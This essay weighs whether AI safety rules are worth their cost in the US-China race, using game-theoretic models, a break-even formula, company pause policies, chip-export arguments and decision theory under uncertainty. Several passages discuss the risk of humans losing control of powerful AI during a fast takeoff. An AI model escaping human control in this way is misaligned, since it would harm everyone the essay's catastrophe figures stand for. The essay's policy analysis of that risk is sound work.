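Trust matters because the rival might be a firm that will never stop, whatever it sees, rather than a reasonable one. Suppose news takes two periods on average to arrive and the other values are as in the example. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, if a firm thinks there is less than a 9 percent chance that its rival is reasonable, both race to disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop together at once or race. Above 17 percent, a firm is willing to stop first, and two reasonable firms will very probably both stop. These thresholds are low because a race in the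 example leads to disaster after one period on average. If the danger is 0.6 per period, the chance must be about 38 percent before a firm will stop first.

Faster detection doesn't always help. It encourages a firm to stop first, because the rival will respond sooner, but it also encourages the firm to keep racing until there is proof that the rival has stopped. If both firms wait for proof, neither stops. With trust at about 8 percent, the two can agree to stop together only if news that a firm has stopped takes longer than 2.3 periods to arrive. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the news takes less than about 0.6 periods. Delays between those values lead to disaster. A monitoring system that reduces a long delay to one in that range could therefore be worse than a slower one, at least between rivals who hardly trust each other.

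In that model a firm that stops can't start again, whereas Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is danger only while the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. The outcome depends on a particular average of the danger of racing.

| Danger of racing | What can happen | Range if *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5 | Range if *g* = 0.9 |
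|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | The firms can't keep to a safe pace | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| In between | They may race or keep to a safe pace | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | They can keep to a safe pace, and constant racing is unstable | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

At the highest levels of danger, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so a rule that forced only the leader to slow down would not hurt it. At middle levels, whether firms race depends on what each expects of the other, and a rule that binds both could move them from racing to a safe pace that both prefer. Faster safety research widens the range in which restraint is possible, because firms gain less by running ahead of it.

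A rival can't respond to models that a firm uses internally but hasn't released. In the middle range, a firm that cheats can build a lead during this hidden period and keep it. In the example with *g* at 0.5, the longest hidden period that cooperation can survive is about a third as long when the danger is constant at 0.7 as when it is 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on its unreleased models. Anthropic has promised to admit such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). American and Chinese developers have no comparable view of each other's unreleased models.

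Both papers are about profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think they might apply to the United States and China. A government can be harder to understand than a firm, and it has reasons to compete besides profit. In the models, the firms also know how dangerous the technology is. Governments that disagree about the danger might also disagree about whether they have any reason to stop.

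### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy's reasoning is that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace.

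Gan's domestic model partly supports this reasoning. In it, a single laboratory that slows drastically achieves about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule and bears most of the burden. But its slowdown still lowers the risk from 75 to 57 percent, even though its rivals keep racing. The claim that a lone pause would increase the danger therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the laboratory that pauses was by far the most careful.

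The new condition also removes the promise when competitors are close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI and Anthropic were level on the Artificial Analysis index in early September 2026, so neither could easily have claimed a significant lead. Fudenberg and Koh's results point to a different promise, in which a company says it will stop whenever its main rivals verifiably stop. Unlike a promise to stop when far ahead, this would give close rivals a reason to stop, and the company would lose little if they refused.

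The pauses of 2026 show that companies will still stop alone for a few weeks when something has visibly gone wrong, but no company is yet known to have stopped for months over a danger that had not materialised.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). An incident channel could help one government learn sooner of an accident in the other's laboratories, if the other chooses to report it. The kind of pause Gan describes would also need inspectors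 to count chips and audit data centres in both countries.

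## What large stakes do to the argument

An opponent of safety rules can accept that a mild rule would delay America by only a few days and still reject it, because so much depends on who wins the race. Alexander himself accepts on Astral Codex Ten that if AI is going to matter a great deal, it also matters a great deal whether free countries get it first. Abiri describes the full position as the belief that every month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve.

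1. Whoever wins the race will shape the future.
2. A rival's victory would be far worse than one's own.
3. A safety rule lowers one's chance of winning, if only slightly.
4. A slight loss of chance times an enormous stake is an enormous loss.
5. So one should reject the rule.

The argument already assumes that regulation lowers the chance of winning only slightly, so pointing this out doesn't answer it. Multiplying that small loss by the stakes is also correct, but it leaves out the benefit of regulation. If the stakes are enormous, a slight fall in the chance of catastrophe matters enormously too, and the conclusion doesn't follow until someone has compared the two.

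### The break-even condition

Let *p* be the regulated side's chance of winning, *r* the risk that its victory ends in catastrophe, and *V* the value of its safe win. Let *r′* and *V′* be the same quantities for the rival. Catastrophe counts as 0, so *V* and *V′* measure how much better than catastrophe each safe win would be. On average the race is worth

*p*(1 − *r*)*V* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r′*)*V′*.

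Suppose a rule lowers *p* by *d* and *r* by *e*. (Here *e* is a cut in risk and has nothing to do with enmity.) Working out the same sum with the rule and subtracting shows that the rule is worth having if

*e*(*p* − *d*)*V* > *d*[(1 − *r*)*V* − (1 − *r′*)*V′*].

The left side is the benefit of a safer win, which counts only if the regulated side still wins. The right side is the harm from losing slightly more often, which depends on how much better winning is than losing, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe in each case.

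Every term in the condition contains either *V* or *V′*, so making both a thousand times larger scales both sides equally and leaves the answer the same. Large stakes alone therefore can't settle whether to adopt a rule, though they increase how much a good rule helps and how much a bad one harms.

The ratio between *V′* and *V* does affect the answer. Suppose the regulated side has an 80 percent chance of winning, with a catastrophe risk of 10 percent against the rival's 20 percent. Suppose also that its own safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the rule lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point. If a safe win by the rival is worth 0.2, the rule has to cut *r* by about 0.94 points, from 10 percent to about 9.06, to make up for that loss. If the rival's safe win is worth 0.9, a cut of 0.23 points is enough. If the rival's safe win is worth −1, which is worse than catastrophe,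 the rule has to cut *r* by 2.2 points.

As a rough assumption, suppose the lead at the end of the race follows a bell curve centered on today's six and a half months and wide enough for the leader to lose one race in five. That one point of *p* is then equivalent to about eight days of lead. Alexander's 2 percent burden, which causes a delay of three to six days, would lower *p* by 0.4 to 0.8 points if copying made up for none of the delay. If a win by the rival is valued at 0.2, the rule would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.3 to 0.7 points to make up for that. Nobody has measured whether laws like SB 53 reduce the risk that much.

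On the same assumption, a month of speed is worth about four points of *p*. With *V′* at 0.2, a rule that caused a month's delay would be worth having if it cut the risk by more than 3.9 points. Abiri describes the belief that no cut could be large enough, even one that removed the risk entirely. That would be true here only if *V′* were below −1.25, which would make the rival's safe victory much worse than a catastrophe.

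### When the rule changes the rival's risk

So far the rival's risk has stayed the same, but a rule on one side can change how careful the other side is. Let *f* be the amount by which the rule lowers *r′*, with a negative *f* if the rival becomes less careful. The left side of the condition then gains the term

*f*(1 − *p* + *d*)*V′*.

The table gives the cut in *r* that the rule must achieve in the same example.

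| Value of the rival's safe win | Rival's risk unchanged | Rival's risk rises by 5 points | Rival's risk falls by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.23 points | 1.42 points | None |
| 0.2 | 0.94 points | 1.20 points | 0.83 points |
| −1 | 2.2 points | 0.82 points | 2.7 points |

The less people fear a rival's victory, the more reason they have to care how the rival responds to the rule. At 0.9, a careless response makes the rule six times harder to justify. If the rival instead becomes slightly safer, for example by using published safety research, the rule is worth having even if it doesn't make the regulated side any safer.

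The bottom row has the opposite implication. Anyone who thinks a safe victory by the rival would be worse than a catastrophe should welcome the rival's carelessness, because a disaster would at least prevent the victory. Few China hawks would say they hope for a Chinese AI disaster that harms everyone. If they don't hope for one, their *V′* is above zero, and in this example a rule that lowers *p* by one point never has to cut the risk by more than 1.14 points, as long as the rival's own risk doesn't rise.

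### "Losing is forever"

In Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan distinguishes merely useful AI from godlike AI, where "losing is forever". That seems to be a reason to put avoiding defeat first.

An AI catastrophe that wiped out humanity would be as irreversible as a permanent dictatorship, so a longer future raises the stakes of both. Permanence matters only by changing how the rival's victory compares with one's own. A country that loses an ordinary technology race can catch up later, so *V′* might be 0.9. If it can never catch up, *V′* might be 0.2.

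The size of the stakes does matter if we don't know which of Krishnan's worlds we are in. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a world with godlike AI, and everything in that world matters a hundred times as much. That world then gets about eleven times as much weight in the decision as the ordinary one, so a legislator should judge the rule almost entirely by its effects there. This is the best case for the argument from large stakes, and it also supports Krishnan's view that people should specify which worlds a rule is meant to protect.

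But godlike AI is also likely to be more dangerous. In his earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander says that everyone he knows who expects a very fast takeoff also expects disaster, because developers would have no chance to fix one version before a far more powerful one replaced it. He complains that some people make conflicting claims, saying both that alignment needs no special attention because AI is just another technology and that it would take too long because America has to win the race. A short delay does little harm if AI is just another technology, and alignment becomes more important if a few months could decide everything.

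The condition supports him. If both sides have a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, the figure in Gan's full-speed takeoff, and *V′* is still 0.2, then a rule that lowers *p* by one point has to cut *r* by only 0.25 points, instead of the 0.94 needed at the lower risks, because winning is worth less when most victories end in disaster. Krishnan could correctly reply that a day's delay lowers *p* more in a fast race. But it would have to lower *p* by almost four times as much before the rule again had to cut *r* by 0.94 points.

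Some people go further and think nobody could control a superintelligence, so it would be equally bad whoever built it. If both risks are 100 percent, the right side of the condition is zero. A country then gains nothing from winning the race, and any rule that makes its AI even slightly safer is worth having.

### How much worse a rival's victory would be

People who want America to beat China often conflate two claims. One is that Chinese developers would be more likely to lose control of their AI, which makes *r′* larger than *r*. The other is that China would make worse use of an AI it did control, which makes *V′* smaller than *V*. One participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, an online discussion of extinction risk, reports that the same people give him different reasons at different times, depending on what they think will persuade the listener.

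The bracket in the break-even condition can be rewritten to separate the claims:

(*r′* − *r*)*V* + (1 − *r′*)(*V* − *V′*).

The first term is the harm from the rival's higher risk, and the second is the harm from its worse use of AI. With *V′* at 0.2, they are 0.10 and 0.64, so worse use accounts for 86 percent of the total. Another participant in the discussion tentatively attributes about two-fifths of the badness of a Chinese victory to a higher risk of losing control and three-fifths to a worse future. At risks of 10 and 20 percent, that split implies a *V′* of about 0.81. A rule that lowered *p* by one point would then have to cut *r* by 0.32 points, a third of the cut needed when *V′* is 0.2. Because he is tentative about the split and does not state those risks, the figure is only an illustration.

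The participants also give plausible reasons why Chinese development might be more dangerous (a higher *r′*). Censorship could hide accidents and reckless decisions from the rest of the world, and China has fewer courts, journalists and voters able to stop a reckless project. But one participant doubts that Washington would be any better at shutting down a profitable and popular technology for everyone's good.

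Alexander thinks that *V′* might be close to *V* if AI brought extreme abundance. He argues in the same Astral Codex Ten essay that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that a ruler who controlled a superintelligence wouldn't need camps because nobody could revolt. He expects any leader who isn't a sadist to let people enjoy the abundance. He concludes that the choice between Chinese and American rule shouldn't "trade off against the chance we survive at all".

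This is too optimistic about power. A ruler may persecute people because he hates them or wants them to share his beliefs, and neither motive disappears when he becomes rich and secure. Alexander would reply that the few leaders close to the frontier of AI aren't that bad, but a permanent regime would also have later leaders. His argument is a reason to doubt that *V′* is near zero, but it doesn't show that *V′* is near 1.

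A rival's victory may also fall short of a takeover. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery disputes the claim that an American win is essential, arguing that "China is not going to invade and topple the United States". That answers the fear of conquest, but a country can lose much of its wealth and influence without being invaded.

At the other extreme, people in the Cold War used to say "better dead than Red". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. By the figures above, they could accept far more. If the only alternative were certain defeat, someone who put *V′* at 0.2 should accept any risk of catastrophe below 84 percent. Even at 0.9, the limit would be 28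 percent. But a mild safety rule lowers the chance of winning by a point or less, so a reason for taking desperate risks to avoid certain defeat is not a reason for rejecting the rule.

Rendall and his co-authors point out that an American victory might not be safe for Americans either, since a monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators inside the United States. This makes little difference to the rule. If an American win had an even chance of turning out no better than a Chinese one, valued at 0.2, its average value would fall from 1 to 0.6. The required cut in risk would fall only from 0.94 to 0.80 points, because making an American win safer would also be worth less.

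### What a lead is for

One participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* wants America to be ahead mainly because a larger lead would let it spend more time on safety without China's agreement. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to race, likewise wanted a healthy lead so that America could "cash in" parts of it for extra work on alignment.

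People with this view can't object to a safety rule merely because it uses up some of the lead, since they want the lead in order to use it for safety. They can object that the rule uses it badly or too early. Rendall and colleagues doubt that America would ever use its lead for safety, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. A law passed now would be one way to make sure that some of the lead goes to safety.

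Another participant argues that governments rarely choose whether America or China gets powerful AI, and that a more realistic choice is whether China gets it six to twelve months after America or three to six months after. The break-even condition has a single winner, so it exaggerates the harm of a short delay if both countries will have the technology within a year. It would understate the harm if a six-month lead let America do something important that a three-month lead did not.

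### The case against racing

Whether a gap of a few months matters depends on whether the first country to build powerful AI can dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine that question in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most capable humans at every kind of mental work. They define racing as basing one's decisions about AI on the wish to build AGI first. A country that races therefore avoids rules that might slow it down.

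Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slightly better AI would be enough for domination, though they don't consider any of their reasons conclusive. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A lead of 15 levels would be hard to build. Rivals can copy or steal a leading model. AI companies' security is only at about the second or third of five recognised levels, and keeping out the best state-backed spies takes the fifth. A country falling badly behind might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Very rapid self-improvement by AI could create a large lead, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no country would dominate.

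A reader of Strange Loop Canon adds that even the first developer to achieve recursive self-improvement might not stay ahead. A competitor that got there a few months later could overtake it by improving faster, unless the first developer used its head start to stop the others, perhaps by buying up all the chips.

The belief that the winner takes everything is dangerous because it gives the losing side a reason to attack before the race ends. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, think such an attack is less likely while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over another's computing projects. But they note that America risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a race would add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Such a war could be catastrophic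 for everyone even if the AI worked perfectly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their argument as a game between two countries. They start with payoffs a supporter of racing might give, then change one number at each step.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | This country races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
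| Racing raises the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In the bottom row, each does best by doing what the other does, which makes it a stag hunt. If the other country refrains, refraining yields 5 and racing yields 3. If the other country races, racing yields 1 and refraining yields 0. With these numbers, a country should refrain if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too.

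The row above it supports the paper's case less than the paper suggests. The paper says racing is no longer the dominant strategy there, but a country that races still never does worse than one that refrains, and it does better if the rival races. The conclusion therefore depends on the last step, which raises the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation. The paper leaves open how likely cooperation is. It also warns readers to trust only the order of the payoffs, not their size, so the one-in-three figure is also illustrative.

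Large stakes don't settle what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and many opponents of American safety rules believe America is in this situation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no country is certain to race and that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely. They also suggest in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination. If it is bad enough, the payoff when only the rival races should be higher than the payoff when both do, and America should refrain even if its rival is certain to race. In the break-even condition, this corresponds to a *V′* well above zero.

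Rejecting a race does not commit anyone to a particular safety rule. A government could refuse to race and still think SB 53 a waste of money, and passing SB 53 would not stop it from racing as hard as it liked. The paper's account of testing, taken from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is its most useful part for choosing rules. Tests can show that a model is more capable than its developer can safely handle, but that knowledge prevents little unless someone can then stop the model's development or release.

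The value of *e* for a testing rule depends on what happens after a model fails. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials halt a training run, so their effect on risk may be small unless developers act on the test results themselves, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A rule that allowed a halt could reduce risk more but would also cause more delay, so judging rules only by the delay they cause makes the weakest ones seem best.

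### Deregulation as a security policy

Abiri accepts national security as the goal and argues that deregulation fails to serve it. He disputes the belief that a lead won by speed will last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Percentages are a poor measure of the gap, as the Arena ratings showed. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023, so America has kept its lead but has had each new capability to itself for only about half a year. An advantage that short would not justify dropping a permanent safeguard unless something decisive happened during that time.

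He also argues that good rules speed up innovation. In a pilot of a voluntary risk framework by the American standards agency NIST, 67 percent of participants said it had streamlined their work. A study of a programme that lets financial start-ups test products under a regulator's supervision found that participants raised 15 percent more money. Neither result is good evidence about binding rules on AI developers. The companies in the pilot had volunteered, and investors may have treated a place in the programme as a mark of quality. The GDPR studies found that a binding rule reduced investment. If he is right about a particular rule, though, *d* is zero or negative and the argument from large stakes doesn't apply to it.

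His strongest claim is that deregulation creates security threats of its own. Without safeguards, American models could help hostile states spread disinformation and help small groups make biological weapons. In the longer term, he expects competition to lead developers to release systems they can't control. These dangers raise *r* and may do so before anyone wins the race. The claim counts against removing safeguards altogether, but it is less useful for judging whether one more form or test would improve security.

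The title of his essay, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, refers to what happens when both countries reason this way. In the earlier example with *V′* at 0.2, the race is worth 75.2 on a scale where America's safe win counts 100. If America drops a rule, gaining one point of *p* but raising its own risk by 0.8 points, the value rises slightly, to 75.3. If China then drops a similar rule, America's chance of winning goes back to 80 percent, but both countries now have a higher risk. The value falls to 74.5, so America's net loss is about seven times as large as its initial gain.

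Beijing does seem to relax its rules with competition in mind. A draft of its 2023 measures on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence, but the final version dropped that requirement. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who calls China's rules "strategically lenient" because they are meant to keep its firms competitive. This shows that Chinese officials weigh speed against control too, but not that they relaxed their rules in response to anything America did.

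### The argument from chip exports

Alexander also argues on Astral Codex Ten that anyone who worries about losing 1 percent of the American lead to safety rules should worry far more about selling advanced chips to China. By the earlier estimates, large chip sales would shorten the lead by roughly thirty times as much as a 2 percent safety burden, and they would not obviously make American AI safer. In the break-even condition, chip sales have a large *d* and an *e* of about zero, so anyone who accepts the argument from large stakes should apply it to exports first.

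Alexander's main example is Sacks, who strongly opposes safety regulation but has worked to loosen export controls. Alexander doesn't think a sober analysis of the race could lead to both positions. He suspects that some people like stories in which regulation is the villain, and that the word "safety" makes the movement an easy target. Krishnan agrees in Strange Loop Canon that there is a lot of motivated reasoning on that side, and thinks chip embargoes are probably good. Rendall and colleagues argue that the government's repeated loosening of its export controls suggests it hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

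Some supporters of chip sales say that shortages make Chinese engineers more efficient, so America will regret having imposed them. Alexander asks whether America should then adopt safety rules a hundred times stricter than the present proposals, since those would leave its own engineers short of chips too. He reports that people then stop believing that shortages are beneficial. Others say that America should keep its lead modest so that China doesn't panic and speed up. Alexander replies that someone who believes this can't oppose safety rules on the ground that they might shrink the lead.

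These replies show that some critics have their priorities wrong, at least by their own standards, and give reason to suspect bad faith. But they don't show that safety rules are harmless. An argument can be sound even if the person making it ignores it elsewhere, and a legislator who wants tight export controls and no safety rules is being consistent. Someone could also support chip sales for a reason that doesn't apply to safety rules, such as the revenue that American chip companies spend on research.

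The safety movement has to be consistent too. If its members support export controls because the American lead is valuable, they can't also say that losing some of it never matters. Alexander avoids this contradiction by arguing that the loss from safety rules in particular is trivial.

A bad export policy would also make safety rules harder to justify. Suppose that chip sales wiped out the American lead and left each country with an even chance of winning. On the bell curve used above, each day of delay would then reduce *p* by about 1.4 times as much as it does now. America would also win less often, so it would benefit less often from its own safety work. With *V′* at 0.2 and the same risks, a rule that caused a given delay would need to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than twice as much as it needs to today.

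## Choosing a policy when the sign is unknown

To use the break-even condition, a legislator has to know how much a rule raises or lowers the chance of winning. Alexander says that nobody knows even the direction of the effect yet. That would be a reason to ignore the race only if the possible gains and losses happened to balance.

Suppose a rule delays American developers by five days. Suppose also that, without it, there is a 40 percent chance that a spy steals work worth 35 days to China. The rule then has a 60 percent chance of costing five days of lead and a 40 percent chance of saving thirty. It will probably hurt, yet on average it gains

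0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 5 = 9 days.

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. The rule breaks even when the chance of a theft is 5/35, or about 14 percent. At 10 percent, it loses a day and a half on average. But two legislators who put the chance at 20 percent and 60 percent should both vote for the rule, even though they disagree on the exact figure.

Some days of lead may also be worth more than others. Suppose America wants to finish some safety work before China catches up. With the rule, its lead will be 177 days whatever happens. Without the rule, its lead will be 182 days, or 147 if there is a theft. If the work takes 170 days, the rule raises the chance of finishing from 60 to 100 percent. If the work takes 180 days, the rule lowers that chance from 60 percent to zero, even though it adds nine days to the average lead.

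### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) describes two ways of not knowing what an action will lead to. She illustrates one of them, simple cluelessness, with someone who helps an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes the timing of their day and that of everyone they pass. Eventually it changes which children are born, and one of them might become a murderous dictator. But refusing to help could produce a dictator in the same way. The two possibilities deserve equal probability, so they give no reason to prefer either choice.

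Greaves claims only that such effects cancel in expected value, because nobody can tell which way they will go. The actual effects behave more like a random walk. After 100 steps, each equally likely to go left or right, a walker is on average about eight steps from the start.

In complex cluelessness, there are systematic reasons on both sides of a decision and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, which may increase the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing requires anyone to give them equal weight. She puts large government decisions, such as whether to raise taxes to pay for schools, in the same class.

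Safety rules in a race mostly resemble the mosquito nets. A mild law might grow into a heavy one, as Krishnan fears, or it might prevent the accident that would lead to a heavy one, as Alexander hopes. Krishnan's argument is about how regulation expands once it exists, and Alexander's is about what frightened governments do. We can't judge the strength of one argument from the strength of the other, so being uncertain about the sign doesn't mean the odds are even. Legislators can ignore a law's effects of the simple kind, such as a Senate hearing making an engineer miss the flight on which she would have met a future co-founder.

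Greaves's *Cluelessness* has critics on both sides. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If that is right, the problem affects every choice anyone makes, including voting against a safety rule. In an essay whose main title is also *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues for cluelessness from unawareness, meaning that people can't weigh consequences they have never thought of. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* replies that a question can be very hard without being hopeless. Someone who finds a question hard expects that investigation might help, while someone clueless in the philosophical sense thinks nobody could reach a reasonable judgment, however carefully they looked.

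Alexander claims on Astral Codex Ten that it's "too early" to know the sign, which implies that it will be easier to know later. That seems right for a rule's effect on the lead, because researchers can measure how long compliance takes and estimate how much Chinese developers copy. But there is almost no evidence about how Beijing would respond to American restraint, so on that question we are much closer to real cluelessness.

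### Deciding without firm probabilities

The simplest response is to make a best guess and act on it. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) quotes the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate policy to "do your best with probabilities and values". Greaves allows that this approach may be correct. The main objection is that a policy that is best under one person's guess may be very bad under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. In the example, a legislator who puts the chance of theft at 15 percent should pass the rule and one who puts it at 13 percent should reject it, though neither could justify choosing one number over the other.

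Others would use a range of probabilities. If the evidence supports any chance of theft between 5 and 50 percent, the rule's average effect lies anywhere between a loss of 3.25 days and a gain of 12.5. On a permissive standard, a choice is acceptable unless some other choice does better at every probability in the range. Passing the rule and rejecting it are then both acceptable, so the legislator gets no guidance. On a strict standard, a choice is acceptable only if no other does better at any probability in the range, so neither passing nor rejecting the rule is acceptable. Greaves thinks the most promising view is that it is indeterminate which choice is acceptable. That may explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable, but it doesn't help the legislator choose.

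A cautious legislator could compare the worst cases. America loses five days with the rule, but the average loss from theft without it could be as high as 17.5 days, so she should pass the rule. This method uses only the highest probability in the range. If the range ran from 1 to 15 percent, the method would still favour the rule by a quarter of a day, although nearly every probability in the range would count against the rule. Mogensen and Thorstad object to worst-case decision rules for this reason.

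*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the best-known argument against ranges. Suppose someone is offered two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather. Someone with a precise probability of rain takes A if it is below 60 percent and B if it is above 40, and so always takes at least one. For someone whose probability is "between 10 and 80 percent", each bet is optional, so the permissive standard allows that person to refuse both and pass up a certain $5.

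The same could happen with two safety rules. One might gain fifteen days if Beijing responds with caution and lose ten if it doesn't, and the other might do the reverse. A legislature that considered each rule optional could reject both and miss a guaranteed gain of five days. It could avoid this by using the midpoint of its range, but Elga points out that it would then be acting as if it had a precise probability. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that his assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. A legislature could, for example, compare whole packages, since passing both rules beats passing neither at every probability, though in practice it usually votes on one bill at a time.

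A third approach is to look for a policy that does acceptably in many possible futures. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a method for this called Robust Decision Making. In a study described by Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. They ran a computer model on 1,611 sets of assumptions and identified the five factors that mattered most to the choice. They then measured each policy's regret, meaning how much worse it did in each future than the best policy for that future. The last step is to search for futures in which the recommended policy fails.

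In the theft example, passing the rule can cause at most five days of regret, if there turns out to be no spy. Rejecting it can cause thirty. A legislator who could tolerate ten days of regret should therefore pass it. (Mogensen and Thorstad have doubts about defining "good enough" by regret, but it is the usual measure.)

However, someone has to decide which futures to include. If compliance might cause the ten-week delay in the most pessimistic estimate above, passing the rule could cause 70 days of regret, and the comparison reverses. Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that counting the futures in which a policy succeeds treats each of them as equally likely. That would bring back the probabilities the method was supposed to avoid, though they think this worry may be answerable.

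### Krishnan's 1,024 worlds

Treating Krishnan's 1,024 possible futures as equally likely would make the probabilities depend on how he divided up the possibilities. Greaves illustrates the general problem with the colour of a book drawn from a shelf. If the options are "red" and "not red", treating them equally gives red a probability of a half, but if they are ten separate colours, red gets a tenth. Krishnan splits each of his five factors into four levels, so each level would get a probability of a quarter. With five levels per factor, there would be 3,125 futures and each level would get a fifth, although nothing about AI or China would have changed.

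Krishnan avoided equal treatment by asking Claude to choose "whatever priors made sense to it". The resulting probabilities are not evidence about the race. We can check a weather forecaster's "30 percent" against how often it rained on the days when she said it, but we can't check Claude's figures that way. They probably reflect what people have written on the subject, so a reader who already knows those opinions would count them twice by treating the figures as new evidence. Running the figures through a thousand simulated worlds adds no information. In Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan himself offers the simulation only as an aid to intuition and warns that changing one factor might change another.

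His decision tree is more useful because people who use it have to say which facts their conclusion depends on. Someone who calls a rule a disaster has to believe in recursive self-improvement, a close race and a meaningful slowdown, all at once. The rules do some harm in three of the tree's eight endings and little or none in the other five. They don't increase America's lead in any of them, although Krishnan grants elsewhere in the essay that they might. The tree can therefore help people judge whether a loss would matter, but not whether the rules would cause one.

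Changing one number at a time in the theft example shows which factors can change the sign. In the starting case, the rule causes five days of delay, the chance of theft is 40 percent, and a theft would mean a loss of 35 days.

| Factor | Low value | Average effect on the lead | High value | Average effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from the rule | 1 day | +13 days | 30 days | −16 days |
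| Chance of a theft that the rule would prevent | 5% | −3 days | 60% | +16 days |
| What the theft would give China | 10 days | −1 day | 90 days | +31 days |
| How much each day of lead matters | As now | +9 days | Ten times as much | +9 days, each worth ten times as much |

Only the delay is among Krishnan's five factors, where it appears as the rules' effect on speed. Takeoff speed mostly belongs in the bottom row, since it changes how much each day is worth but not which way the lead moves. Alignment difficulty affects how much danger a rule can remove, so it can change whether the rule is good or bad overall, but not whether the rule helps or hurts the lead. Krishnan lists China's catch-up time, but the share of China's progress that comes from copying matters more, because security rules can reduce only that part. His list also leaves out whether China would respond with more caution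 or less.

### Three rules compared

For any rule, it helps to consider separately whether a legislature can repeal it and whether the legislature can reverse its effects.

| Rule | Deciding unknown | What would resolve it | Can a legislature reverse the law? | Can it reverse the effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting with security duties | Whether the duties stop theft or copying that companies would otherwise have allowed | Authorised attempts to break in, before and after the duties begin | Yes | Mostly, since the delay is a few days |
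| Mandatory audits before release | How many serious faults auditors find that developers miss, and how long they take | Known faults planted in test models; audit times for real releases | Yes, though auditors would lobby to keep it | Mostly, if audits are short |
| One-sided halt | How much of the follower's progress comes from the leader | How far the follower falls back when the leader blocks copying but keeps working | Yes, quickly | Slowly, and perhaps not at all once the follower has overtaken |

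Reporting with security duties is the easiest of these to justify, but its benefit is hard to measure. By the earlier estimate, a rule that slows the leader by 2 percent makes up for the slowdown if it cuts copying by 1.3 percent. A change that small would never show up in measurements of China's lag, which differ by months. A government would have to test the security directly, by hiring a team to try to steal a dummy set of model weights from each developer. If the team failed as often before the duties began as afterwards, the rule would be adding little. The reports would also help legislators judge whether they need heavier rules.

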